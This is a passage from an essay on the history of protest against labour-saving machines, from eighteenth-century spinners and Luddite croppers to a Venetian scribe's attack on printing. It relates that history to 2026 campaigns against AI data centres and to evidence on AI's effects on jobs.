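This loss was enormous compared with the boom years but smaller compared with 1770, because much of what the weavers lost was extra pay for a skill that had briefly been scarce. The customary wage that a weaver defended in 1825 was about one generation old. His complaint was still about his livelihood, and in cotton the harm that the weavers had feared in 1812 did happen.

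### How long the gains took

In the Lords debate of 1812, the Earl of Lauderdale said that better machinery soon increased the demand for labour. He was right about the weavers of the 1780s, but pay for workers as a whole took much longer to rise. Allen (2009), in *Engels' Pause*, finds that real wages (wages adjusted for prices) stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century, while output per worker grew and the rate of profit doubled. Wages began to keep up with output only after the middle of the century, although Allen's later paper dates the first rise to around the 1840s. A weaver who was thirty in 1820 would have been at least fifty by then, and his trade had almost disappeared.

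Wages can stagnate for reasons other than machines, so this doesn't prove that everyone who complained about a machine was right. But it does show that what was expected "soon" could take most of a working life.

Many economists doubt that technology has ever caused mass unemployment lasting for years. According to Schneider, these economists, including the Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr, point out that people raised the same alarm in the 1960s, when unemployment in rich countries did not obviously rise. The overall record supports them, since Schneider and Vipond (2023) accept in *The Past and Future of Work* that new jobs have outnumbered lost ones over two centuries, though they add that some workers became unemployed or found their skills worth less.

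Schneider calls hand spinning atypical because few machines have threatened so large an occupation or improved on it so quickly. The case is a counterexample to the claim that mass technological unemployment has never happened, but it is a poor basis for predicting the effects of the next machine. Part of the disagreement may also be about what counts as unemployment. Few women in 1770 had a single occupation, and most statistics would not count a spinner as unemployed if she lost her winter earnings but still worked at harvest.

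### Loud protests and quiet losses

The spinners did not stage the greatest uprising of the period, as they should have if protest had followed harm closely. Crowds did destroy some spinning machines in the 1770s, and a booklet of 1780 proposed taxing the machines because they replaced workers. Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire that year, but the government did nothing. Later complaints were milder. *The Industrial Revolution* mentions "uneasiness" among spinners in two Devon towns in 1791, and complaints at Kendal that soon died down. At Pucklechurch in Gloucestershire, spinners had to make finer thread for the same pay per pound, so they worked harder for the same money. A loss like that gives people no obvious occasion to gather in protest.

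The spinners were also badly placed to resist. They worked in their own homes, scattered across the country, and many lost only part of the family income. In the northern textile districts, cheap yarn created more work for male weavers, so some households may have gained overall. Griffin notes that almost all machine-breakers were men, but also warns that grumbling and threats were seldom recorded, so the spinners may have objected more than the records show.

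Threshing machines also show a long delay between harm and protest. In 1791, a Wimbledon farmer named Patterson bought one and offered to thresh his neighbours' crops with it, and the local labourers muttered about burning it. This is the earliest recorded threat of its kind, yet in many places farmers used the machines for decades without collective opposition, until 1830. Adoption sped up after 1810, so some of the harm was recent, but the machines alone don't explain why riots broke out in so many places within a few months.

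Much of the explanation is that riots spread. Aidt and colleagues followed the unrest week by week and found that one riot within ten kilometres raised the expected number in a parish the following week by more than half. The riots began in Kent, but Kent was no worse off than the other cereal-growing counties of the south-east. *Structural factors or contagion?* (Aidt and Leon, 2018) reports that riots were more common in parishes that depended on farming and in those with people able to organise one, such as craftsmen and shopkeepers. Contagion then multiplied the effect of these local conditions by 2.65 on average. In November 1830 a radical shoemaker from Maidstone led two or three hundred labourers around demanding money and making political speeches. A parish with the same machines might have stayed quiet if it had no one like him to organise a riot.

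The amount of protest is therefore a poor measure of harm. People can lose a lot without protesting much, and protests may be common only because the neighbours were already rioting or somebody knew how to organise. The amount of protest is also poor evidence of status anxiety. The croppers protested far more than the spinners and had more rank to lose, but they also worked together in shops and had long experience of acting as a trade.

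Protest can also come before most of the harm. When crowds attacked power looms at Stockport in April 1812, the machines were still rare. Allen cites an estimate of only 2,400 for the following year. Weavers' wages had not yet collapsed, despite the slump. Most of the weaving jobs disappeared in the 1830s and 1840s, after the Swing riots, which Griffin calls the last great wave of machine-breaking in England.

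## What motive and defeat can show about an objection

Parish returns could confirm that threshing machines took winter work, regardless of how the men who broke the machines felt about their social rank. Few objections to machines are checked against evidence in this way. Critics more often dismiss an objection because the objectors were protecting their own interests or because they lost.

### Where a belief comes from

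Someone who rejects a belief because of its origin commits the genetic fallacy. In an example from LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy*, a senator asks who is responsible for a crisis, and the president replies that the charge is "politically motivated". The president may be right about the motive, but he hasn't answered the question.

Dismissing a claim because it serves the speaker's interests is also a circumstantial ad hominem, an attack on the speaker's situation instead of the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose studies find that pollution from their factories is within the legal limit. Those studies may be sound even though they serve the industrialists' interests.

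Klement (2002) explains in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* why a belief's bad origin does little to show that the belief is false. Wishful thinking and consulting a Magic 8-Ball are both unreliable ways to form beliefs, but the toy still gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right. To show that a belief is probably false from its origin alone, a critic must show that it came from a process that is wrong more often than right. Klement calls such processes "anti-reliable" and thinks they are rare, giving the example of a teenager determined to believe the opposite of whatever his parents believe.

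Status anxiety would have to make people who lost rank behave like that teenager and object mostly to harmless machines. The trades in this history suggest otherwise, because a machine that lowered a trade's rank usually also threatened its pay. And slavery was no less wrong if some abolitionists opposed it because they had lost status.

A bad origin can still leave a belief unjustified. A weaver who decided in 1812 that power looms would ruin his trade, merely because he disliked the local mill owner, was right but had no good reason to think so.

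### When motive matters

Anyone with a boat and a weighted line can check the harbour pilot's claim that storms move the sandbank. Once someone has measured the channel, her lost fees don't affect whether she is right. But a captain who arrives at night, just after a storm, can't measure it and has only her word. Her interest then matters because it affects how likely she is to raise a false alarm.

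Suppose she would warn him nine times out of ten if the sandbank had moved and one time in ten if it hadn't. Her warning then makes the odds of danger nine times higher. If she wants the work so badly that she would warn him nine times out of ten either way, her warning is no evidence that the channel is dangerous or that it is safe, and he should go back to what he thought before.

Most people who hear about a new machine are in the captain's position. Jason (2011) quotes the philosopher Christopher Johnson, who argues that because our reasoning is limited and we sometimes cannot look into a matter ourselves, a speaker's character can count when we decide whose advice to follow. This seems right for testimony, though a witness with a different interest is often easier to find than one with a perfect character. For instance, the exhibition jury that gave the pianotype a medal was a better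 witness than the typesetters on what the machine would do to typesetters' jobs.

Motive also matters when someone uses the protest itself as evidence. For example, someone might argue that croppers would not have risked hanging in 1812 unless the machines really threatened their living. Klement calls this self-referential abduction, which infers that a belief is true because its truth best explains why people hold it. A critic can fairly answer that the croppers were defending their rank, which might explain the risks equally well. If the critic is right, the argument fails. The shearing frame may still have ruined the croppers, but showing that would require other evidence.

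The same rules apply to people who profit from a machine. The Yorkshire mill owners who campaigned to repeal the old wool laws had at least as much money at stake as the croppers. Their interest didn't make their case for machinery false, but it was a reason not to take their word for it. The same is true of an AI company's assurances about the safety of its own models.

### The monk who attacked printing

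Printing reached Venice in 1469. About five years later Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe on the nearby island of Murano, asked the Doge, the city's chief magistrate, to suppress the presses. *Scribe Filippo de Strata's Polemic Against Printing* gives a translation of his address, in which he was open about his own interest. He wrote that printers had driven him and other "writers", meaning scribes, from their homes, and that "a true writer dies of hunger". He sent the address with a book of saints' lives that he had translated and copied himself, hoping for a gift or reward in return. He also accused the printers of corrupting the young with cheap editions of the Roman love poets Ovid and Tibullus.

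Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* separates the complaints he made as a monk, about morals, from those he made as a scribe, about income. This distinction helps identify his motives, but to judge his claims, it is more useful to ask which ones anyone could check.

De Strata was right that printers undercut scribes. Kostylo (2008), in *Commentary on Johannes of Speyer's monopoly 1469*, puts the cost of producing a printed book at a quarter or a fifth of that of a handwritten one. He may have lost work himself, but he exaggerated the scribes' ruin. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing*, scribes were still much in demand decades after the first presses opened, and one of them, Zacharias Callierges, became a printer and then returned to work as a scribe when his printing business failed. Richardson, in *Manuscript Culture in Renaissance Italy*, finds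 that texts continued to circulate in manuscript.

He also complained that printed books were full of mistakes, a claim readers could check against a good manuscript. Engelsberg Ideas confirms that printers produced many faulty editions of the classics. A wildly inaccurate Ovid from Bologna became the standard edition because it was printed first, while a much better one, printed in Rome a few months later, was forgotten. Delloso (2015), in *Litre de stampa son caliginose*, notes that humanists, the scholars who studied classical texts, shared his fear of errors. One of them, Niccolò Perotti, wrote in 1470 that the books in circulation were so inaccurate that it would have been better never to print them. Lost copying work can't easily explain why scholars agreed with a scribe, although they had their own standing to protect.

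He also claimed that students absorb a text only by copying it out. A school could have tested this by giving half its pupils printed books and making the other half copy theirs.

His fear of heresy was well founded. He thought crude Italian translations of the Bible would encourage ignorant people to interpret it for themselves, and printing did later help spread the Reformation. But whether that was a harm depends on one's view of the Reformation, and a Protestant would call it a benefit.

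The charge of moral corruption combines several claims. Anyone could find out whether the printers sold Ovid, but it was much harder to find out whether a girl who read him behaved differently afterwards, and no evidence could settle which behaviour was sinful. The books people most often kept at home were books of hours, which are prayer books, so describing the market as full of filth was at least one-sided.

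Some of what he wrote can't be checked. He told the Doge that writing "is a maiden with a pen, a harlot in print". He sneered at the "asses" who could now go to school, and at men who used cheap books to turn themselves into doctors in three years. Here he does seem to have been defending the exclusivity of learning. Giovanni Andrea de Bussi, a bishop, praised printing for much the same effect, since even the poorest man could now build up a library.

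*Scribe Filippo de Strata's Polemic Against Printing* suggests that Filippo's main motive was competition on price and that his moral arguments were secondary. That may well be true, but the Bologna Ovid was full of errors whatever his motive.

The printers' claims need checking too. In 1492 Paganino de Paganini, who feared that unfair rivals would ruin him, said that his edition of the Bible had cost more than 4,000 ducats. Kostylo concedes that he may have exaggerated. Paper and labour for 930 copies of a Bible printed in Venice in 1478 came to about 450 to 500 ducats. Paganini's figure included equipment, and his edition may have been much larger, so the comparison doesn't show that he lied. The Venetian authorities could have checked his claim by asking to see his bills.

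Printers also wanted to keep competitors out. Johannes of Speyer, the German who brought printing to Venice, obtained a five-year monopoly on all printing there, which lapsed when he died a few months later. Later printers asked for exclusive rights to particular books, and by 1526 the city had granted at least 254 such privileges. They argued that competition would otherwise wipe out their investment, and a cropper might have said the same about his seven years of training.

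### Whether lost dignity is a real harm

Hobsbawm counted "freedom and dignity" as part of the standard of living that workers were trying to keep. If he was right, some objections that look status-driven are substantive.

There is a good case for his view. A labourer might earn his winter income by threshing or draw the same sum in poor relief, but on relief he depended on parish officials for his bread. Cockburn's compositors kept their jobs and still felt diminished, so a record of their wages would not show everything they lost. An outsider can check at least some of these losses by asking who sets the pace of the work, or whether a man can refuse a bad master and still eat. People also give up money for independence, which suggests that they value it for its own sake.

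The main argument against counting dignity is that a person's standing often depends on somebody else having less of it. The compositor who looked down on the "Natties" felt degraded when his work became more like theirs. To restore his pride in full, his union would have had to keep them beneath him. If a loss like his counted the same way as lost wages, any privileged group could claim harm whenever the people below it got better work or more respect. Hurt pride is also easy to claim and hard to disprove.

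This argument is strong against objections about lost rank but much weaker against objections about lost independence, because nobody else has to be poorer or less respected for a labourer to live without poor relief. Losing that independence is a substantive loss in the ordinary sense, and it belongs with lost wages when people weigh up a machine.

The compositor's hurt at losing rank was real too. But being hurt by a loss doesn't entitle a person to every remedy for it. A newspaper could have restored part of compositors' dignity, without harming anyone else, by giving them some control over how the new system worked. Giving them the sole right to the keyboards, however, would have harmed other workers.

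### What machine-breaking achieved

The Luddites' threatening letter to Mr Smith, near Holmfirth, gave him a strong reason to pull down his shearing frames but no reason to believe that they did any harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that threats can be reasons to act but are irrelevant as evidence for a belief. The same reasoning applies to the troops the government sent against the Luddites, a much larger force than Wellington had taken to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. The troops' ability to stop men from breaking machines was not evidence of what the machines did to wages.

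Hobsbawm argued that machine-breaking sometimes worked, though people often assume it always failed and still treat the Luddites' defeat as showing that they were wrong. Rioting miners in the north-east burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable pay rise. In 1765 they smashed machines and set fire to coal, and won the freedom to choose a new employer when their yearly contracts ended. The threat alone could discourage wage cuts. In 1829 a Lords committee asked a leading colliery manager whether owners could cut miners' wages without risking the destruction of the mines, and he said he thought they could not.

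These miners were bargaining over pay and conditions. Keeping a new machine out was harder, but some workers managed it for a while. Hobsbawm thought the Wiltshire shearmen's attacks of 1802 had certainly postponed mechanisation there. According to an 1816 petition he cited, Trowbridge had no gig mills or shearing frames during the war, "but sad to relate it is now Increasing Every Day".

The petition is not conclusive. The petitioners had a reason to stress how suddenly conditions had worsened, and they linked the change to the end of the war, which affected the wool trade in many other ways. Parliament had also repealed the ban on gig mills in 1809. Still, even a ten-year delay would have mattered a great deal to a shearman who was forty-five in 1802.

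Hobsbawm thought the farm labourers of 1830, among the weakest workers in the country, had been the most successful of all. They soon lost the wage rises they had won, but threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale".

Their employers deserve some of the credit. A magistrates' clerk at Hindon in Wiltshire reported that where the crowds had not destroyed the machines, farmers had put them out in the open to be destroyed. Many other farmers laid their machines aside to placate the labourers, or because their landlords told them to. Lord Melbourne, the Home Secretary, had to reprimand magistrates who were advising people to stop using the machines. Hobsbawm points out that new machines seldom paid for themselves at once, and a farmer making little from his machine had less reason to risk a fire in his barn. He admits that nobody can tell how much of the success was due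 to the labourers and how much to employers who disliked the machines themselves.

Transformer finds very few cases in which workers blocked a technology entirely and for good. Hobsbawm likewise accepted that machine-breaking could not stop industrial capitalism as a whole. But few of the people in these disputes needed to block a technology permanently to get what they wanted, which for a labourer in 1831 was work for the coming winter.

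### Why the outcome doesn't settle the merits

The success or failure of an objection doesn't show whether it was sound. The Wiltshire shearmen and the Yorkshire croppers did the same job and objected to the same machines. The shearmen seem to have held the machines off for years, while the croppers' campaign collapsed within months. If the outcome showed whether an objection was sound, the same objection would have been sound in Wiltshire and unsound in Yorkshire, and would have become unsound in Wiltshire once the machines arrived there.

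The outcome depended heavily on the government. During the weavers' riots of 1726–27, ministers in London dismissed talk of sedition and told both sides to settle their differences and prepare a petition. Parliament then approved an agreement that gave the weavers most of what they wanted. From the 1790s the Home Office took a much harder line. Weavers who rioted in 1727 therefore had a far better chance of success than those who rioted in 1812, however good or bad their arguments were.

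Timing mattered too. Hobsbawm notes that employers tended to bring in machines when trade was good and displaced workers could find other jobs. By the time trade turned bad, employers had recruited new people to run the machines, and the displaced workers had lost their bargaining power.

Another explanation for the Luddites' defeat, from Transformer, is that far more people stood to gain from cheap cloth than to lose by it. If so, that is a good argument for allowing the machines, but it doesn't show that the losers were mistaken about their own losses. The winners could also have compensated them out of the gains.

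Victory is no better a guide than defeat to whether an objection was sound. The printers' unions kept most women off the linotype because they had enough control over hiring. The labourers of 1830 may have saved their winter work, but that doesn't show whether their villages were better off. To judge that, one would have to compare what the labourers earned by threshing with how the extra cost affected farmers, bread prices and other jobs.

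Defeat does let historians test the objectors' forecasts. The power loom spread, so Allen could measure what happened to weavers' wages. Printing continued, so we can say that de Strata was right about heresy and too pessimistic about scribes. When resistance succeeds, there is no such evidence. Hobsbawm mentions a belief that fear of the Norwich weavers kept new machines out of their city. If it did, the best available evidence of what those machines would have done to Norwich is what they did in towns that adopted them.

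## Opposition to AI over jobs and data centres

Fear of the weavers may have kept new machines out of Norwich. In 2026, voters in dozens of American towns tried to keep out data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems. The November elections included 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to Schulz (2026) in *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*. All but one of the year's measures went against development. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Miller (2026) in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*. By August, more than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centres, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

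Other people object to AI because they expect it to take jobs. That is closer to the Luddites' objection. It needs different evidence from objections to data centres, because a data centre can disturb its neighbours with noise or raise their electricity bills without threatening anyone's work.

### What the campaigns ask for

Some campaigns seek to ban data centres entirely. In Monterey Park, in southern California, 88 percent of voters approved a permanent ban, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes two mothers in Hilliard, Ohio, where Amazon is building beside a playground and close to a school. One, who can no longer see deer among the trees, has been collecting signatures for a statewide ban. The other can now hear the highway from her house. In December 2025, Senator Bernie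 Sanders called for a national moratorium on building data centres to "give democracy a chance to catch up", according to Nichols (2026), in *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It’s Time for a Luddite Renaissance*.

Other campaigns seek public votes on large projects. In Janesville, Wisconsin, after a developer's plan for a data centre on the site of an old General Motors plant had already failed, almost 63 percent of voters decided that any plan for the site worth more than $450 million must go to a referendum. In Port Washington, where Oracle is building a $15 billion campus, 66 percent voted to require a public vote on large tax-incremental districts, which use the extra tax from a development to pay for its costs. Ballotpedia's *Local ballot measure elections in 2026* (2026) gives the threshold as $10 million. Both rules would apply to car factories as well as data centres, and business groups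 complained about this.

New York became the first state to pause large data centres when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order on 14 July. The order stops the state's environmental department from issuing discretionary permits for any data centre able to use 50 megawatts or more, according to *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner. The pause lasts until officials have studied the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. People call it a one-year moratorium because Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline. It exempts data centres that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care, education or certain kinds of research.

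The legislature had already passed a stricter bill, which applies to data centres of 20 megawatts or more and would create separate electricity and water rates for large ones. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the bill had not yet reached Hochul on 2 December. NY Renews (2026), a coalition that supports the bill, accuses data centres of using huge amounts of fresh water, polluting the air, threatening jobs and raising utility bills. Even so, the bill would let companies build again after a year, under tighter rules.

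In Michigan the argument has been as much about who decides whether a data centre is built as about the project itself. The developer Related Digital wanted to build a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle in Saline Township, a farming community of fewer than 3,000 people. In September 2025 the township board voted 4–1 against rezoning the land. The developer and the landowners sued, and the board then voted 4–1 to settle, as The Gander Newsroom (2025) reports. The utility, DTE, asked state regulators to fast-track approval of the power supply. Michigan's attorney general called this "a secret deal" and demanded a full hearing, according to Michigan Public's *Data center battles* (2025).

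Governor Gretchen Whitmer, from the attorney general's own party, praised the project as the largest in the state's history and attended the ground-breaking on 1 June 2026 (Lim, *AI backlash*, 2026). She apparently told Oracle's chief executive, "We're used to people saying no and doing it anyway" (Inside Climate News, *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers*). Nine days after the ground-breaking, the township adopted a one-year moratorium on industrial development (The Sun Times News, *Saline Township Approves Industrial Moratorium as Data Center Work Continues*, 2026), but it came too late to stop the data centre. The township's treasurer had resigned in May, citing death threats (Planet Detroit, 2026).

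### Where the 70 percent comes from

The widely reported figure of about 70 percent opposed to a local data centre comes from a Gallup survey conducted on 2–18 March 2026. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) puts opposition at 71 percent, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. Gallup asked about building "a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence" and offered four answers, from strongly favour to strongly oppose, with no middle option.

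Gallup's respondents had to pick a side or give no opinion, which probably raised the figure for opposition a good deal. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a similar question in February and March, and only 49 percent were opposed. When the centre asked again in June and July, a quarter of people chose "neither", according to its *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

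Opposition has certainly grown, whichever question is better. In Annenberg's surveys it rose from 49 to 61 percent in about four months. Embold Research, which polls registered voters, found a rise from 52 percent in December 2025 to 70 percent in May, according to Techstrong IT's *Data Center Opposition Is Rising Quickly* (2026). As recently as November 2025, a poll by Harvard and MIT researchers found 40 percent in support and 32 percent opposed, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a much higher figure, reporting that 90 percent of comments at local government meetings are negative, but this reflects only the people who attend, and contented neighbours seldom do.

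Gallup found no meaningful difference in opposition by income or education. Richer people should object more if residents were mainly defending an exclusive neighbourhood, so exclusivity is a poor explanation of opinion nationally. The survey leaves open whether it matters among the people who run the campaigns, a limit that also applied to Wood and Hughes's survey evidence on pornography. Exclusivity might motivate some campaigners. The Nation summarises an article by Alissa Quart about activists in Northern Virginia who joined mostly to protect their homes and "exclusive private communities".

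### The building or the technology

The knitters at Bulwell broke the wide frames and left the ordinary ones. Opponents of data centres seem to be selective too. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to local sites rose by 12 points while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country hardly changed. Among people who used AI many times a month or almost daily, 60 percent opposed a local data centre, about the same as the 64 percent among people who never used it. In a poll published by America Is All In (2026), people supported building data centres in the United States by 43 percent to 34, but opposed building them in their own community by 44 to 35.

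In the Harvard and MIT poll, data centres had less support than car factories or e-commerce warehouses but more than petrochemical plants. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the survey, says in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* that people judge data centres as they judge other big industrial projects. The poll was taken before most of the rise in opposition. By March 2026, Gallup found that 71 percent of people opposed a local data centre, compared with 53 percent who opposed a local nuclear plant.

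Gallup calls this a "not in my backyard" attitude. The phrase usually implies selfishness, and it can be selfish to want AI while other people live beside the data centres. But even a self-interested objection to noise or traffic is substantive, because both can be measured.

A total ban means something different here than it did in the printing trade. The Paris typesetters who excluded women in 1849 without setting any terms kept out competitors who might have done the job equally well at the same price, whereas Monterey Park's voters banned what they expected to harm them. Their ban may be excessive, but people worried only about noise or water might ask for one if they didn't trust anyone to enforce a limit.

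### The case that the alarm is junk science

Critics think most of these fears are unfounded. Harsanyi (2026), in *Luddites, Deploying Junk Science and Scaremongering, Are Winning the Debate*, compares the alarm with the earlier panic over fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. Rainey Center, which has polled voters on the subject, argues that the opposition rests on misinformation and "crumbles when voters get the facts". Few people in a CBS News poll claimed to know a lot about data centres (*More oppose than favor data centers in their area*, 2026).

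The critics have a point about how opinion has moved. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, compares Pew Research Center surveys from January and August 2026. The share of adults calling data centres mostly bad rose on every subject:

| Effect of data centres on | January (%) | August (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' quality of life | 30 | 49 | 19 |
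| The environment | 39 | 54 | 15 |
| Household energy bills | 38 | 50 | 12 |
| Jobs in the area | 15 | 24 | 9 |
| Local tax income | 12 | 21 | 9 |

The evidence on all five probably didn't worsen at once. People may have come to dislike data centres in general and then rated them worse on everything, or they may have heard more from campaigners as protests spread, much as the Swing riots spread from parish to parish. Each complaint still has to be checked separately, because none of this makes any of them false, and neither would a mistaken panic over fracking.

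**Power.** Data centres need a great deal of electricity. In May 2026, New York's grid operator had requests from data centres for nearly 12 gigawatts, more than 8 of them from 2025. The Saline site would draw 1.4 gigawatts, and WKAR (2026) reports that supplying all the data centres in DTE's plans could take the equivalent of six nuclear plants the size of Michigan's Palisades. These figures overstate what companies will build, because developers can request power for sites that never open.

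Whether data centres raise their neighbours' electricity bills depends on who pays for the new power stations and lines. Virginia has the largest concentration of data centres in the United States. Its legislature's auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, found in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that data centres were then paying their full share of the cost of power. But they expected growing demand to raise other customers' costs, by 2040 adding $14 to $37 a month for a typical household served by the state's main utility. So the objectors were right, at least in Virginia, that data centres push bills up, though much of the harm was still a forecast.

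The campaigners' claims about water are too sweeping. The Virginia auditors found that most data centres used about as much water as a large office building or less, but a few used far more. A town therefore needs to know how a particular site will cool its computers. The auditors also found that constant noise from some sites was a real problem for people living nearby.

**Jobs and taxes.** Supporters' claims also need checking. In Gallup's follow-up survey in April, 55 percent of people who favoured a local data centre mentioned jobs. Most of those jobs are in construction, and the auditors estimate that a typical large building permanently employs around 50 people. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, cites earlier interviews in which residents were sceptical about jobs. Tax breaks are harder to judge because they cost the public a lot if the company would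 have come anyway, but nothing if it would have gone elsewhere.

Documents support the complaint about secrecy best. In Wrightstown, Wisconsin, residents learned that village leaders had held preliminary talks with a developer, and 87 percent of voters then rejected data centres in an advisory vote. In a community in Macomb County, Michigan, residents used a freedom-of-information request to obtain emails between officials and a developer, according to Planet Detroit (2026). Officials denied that anyone was planning a data centre, and the emails don't prove that anyone was. Stephanie Justice, whose organisation campaigns for openness about these projects, told Schulz that voters were "tired of being cut out".

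"Junk science" is therefore a fair description of some claims about water, but not of the worry about bills, which the state's own auditors shared, or of objections to secrecy, which aren't scientific claims.

The surveys also differ on which harm matters most to people. Embold's poll suggests that electricity costs drive much of the opposition. In the Harvard and MIT poll, worries about quality of life mattered twice as much as electricity prices in explaining support. Gallup's figures fit the Harvard and MIT result better. Worry about the environment was associated with a 26-point difference in opposition, compared with only 8 points for worry about the cost and supply of energy.

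### Whether better terms reduce opposition

If people object to particular harms, opposition should fall when a developer removes them, and polls suggest that it would. Embold found that voters looked more favourably on data centres that generate much of their own power on site from renewable sources. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) describes voters as receptive to local data centres that run on clean energy. The firm did the poll for Climate Power, a group that campaigns for such data centres. In Rainey Center's survey, 66 percent of voters wanted a law requiring operators, before they build, to sign community benefits agreements, which promise money or services to the host town.

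These answers are about hypothetical projects, so respondents could be agreeable without consequence. Actual disputes are less encouraging for developers. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026) reports that the council in Mason, Michigan, passed an ordinance to regulate data centres, then repealed it after residents who thought it inadequate gathered 700 signatures to overturn it. At another Michigan township meeting in May, a resident offered to help set up a committee of experts to write safeguards for a possible Microsoft data centre. She also asked whether the board would like to be known as the township that had fought the data centre and won. Pendell (2026) reports that when a proposed moratorium failed, some of the audience booed and called for the recall of members who had voted against it.

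Saline Township is the nearest thing to a test of whether better terms reduce opposition. The data centre contracts there include rules strict enough that Whitmer, who refuses to sign a moratorium, wants to write them into state law. Yet people were still protesting at the end of July. In Nottingham in 1811, by contrast, frame-breaking subsided once the hosiers restored the old prices. But the Saline protesters had a grievance that the contracts could not address. Their board had voted against the data centre, and the developer had sued and got it anyway. Better terms might have satisfied more people if the township had been free to refuse them.

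### What AI has done to jobs so far

Economists studying AI's effect on jobs have mostly compared occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks with occupations in which it can do fewer. Caprettini and Voth similarly compared parishes with and without threshing machines. The 2026 results on AI and jobs are mixed.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In *Generative AI*, the Banque de France (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it detected no fall in the total number of people employed. The two findings are compatible because employers can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone.

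Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reports in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must have contributed. A Canadian graduate who can't find a job, much like a knitter in the slump of 1811, can't tell how much of the trouble comes from the machine. The same doubt applies to the other two studies, because employers in exposed occupations may have had reasons unrelated to AI to cut back after 2022.

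David Friedberg, a technology investor and White House adviser, goes well beyond this evidence. NPR's *Get with the times* quotes him calling the idea that AI will destroy jobs "a Luddite idea that is being disproven every single day". He is right that employment has not collapsed so far, but he is probably wrong about beginners in jobs exposed to AI. A few years without mass unemployment also can't disprove a prediction about later years. Handloom weavers, for example, suffered their worst losses after 1812.

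People who do not stand to lose from AI have also warned about job losses. Nichols points out that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, speculated in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. His warning is useful corroboration because his interests are very different from a clerk's. However, he has his own interest in making it, since investors may like to hear that a product can replace so many workers.

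If people oppose AI because it threatens their livelihood, those in exposed jobs should oppose it more. A good test would ask people about their occupation and their views on AI. Annenberg's survey comes fairly close because it asked how often people used AI. Among people who had not used it in the past month, 54 percent expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of the heaviest users. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for party, age, education, income and other characteristics.

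This may not count against the livelihood explanation. People who use AI a lot probably tend to work in jobs that it can partly do, but people who dislike AI may avoid it. A designer who has lost clients to AI and refuses to use it would appear in the survey as a non-user. Respondents' general optimism about AI also did not extend to its effect on jobs. The share of all respondents who expected AI to harm employment was 46 percentage points higher than the share who expected it to help. Many people who like using AI must therefore still fear for jobs.

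Young adults' employment losses may not explain their opposition to local data centres. They have the clearest losses in the employment studies, and under-30s were the most opposed to local data centres in Annenberg's survey, at 70 percent, but Gallup found no meaningful difference by age. Blocking a local data centre would also do little for a graduate whose rivals can use AI that runs elsewhere.

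### People who call themselves Luddites

Politicians still avoid the name "Luddite". Sanders answered his critics with "I am not a Luddite", and Salon reports that Senator Chris Murphy gave students a similar assurance in May 2026 while advising them to resist efficiency. Others have adopted the name. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who wrote the Luddite history *Blood in the Machine* (2023), told NPR that the real Luddites were "anti-technology being used to exploit people". Nichols thinks there is no shame in belonging to their tradition of refusing machines that owners impose on workers.

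Merchant's description fits the Nottinghamshire knitters better than the Yorkshire croppers, who would not accept shearing frames on any terms. Nichols blurs the trades further when he writes that croppers resisted power looms, which threatened weavers' work. People who adopt the Luddite name tend to invoke the more moderate half of the movement.

Some of them object instead to smartphones and social media. Students in the new campus Luddite clubs are giving up smartphones, often because they worry about what social media does to mental health. In New York, anonymous activists organised a "Summer of Ludd", a series of events without social media. They do not fear for their wages or, as far as anyone can tell, their status. They can also largely solve the problem by putting their phones away, whereas a cropper could not protect his job by refusing to use a shearing frame.

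The essay in Transformer predicts that the AI backlash will fail because too many people gain from AI, as too many gained from cheap cloth, for its opponents to win. That is plausible for AI as a whole, which 59 percent of Americans in Annenberg's survey had used at least a few times in the past month. The argument is weak for data centres, because the heaviest AI users oppose a local one almost as often as everybody else. Users don't have to accept a data centre nearby to benefit from AI.

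A town can therefore block a data centre without slowing AI much if the developer builds in the next county. The effect could be larger if enough counties refuse. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises some forecasts of AI's future for leaving out this kind of organised opposition, which can change a technology's course without stopping it. In New Jersey, opponents of higher electricity bills have already changed some of the terms for data centres. In July 2026 the state created a separate process for setting data centres' electricity rates, according to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), but did not ban the centres.

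## Professionals who object to AI in their own field

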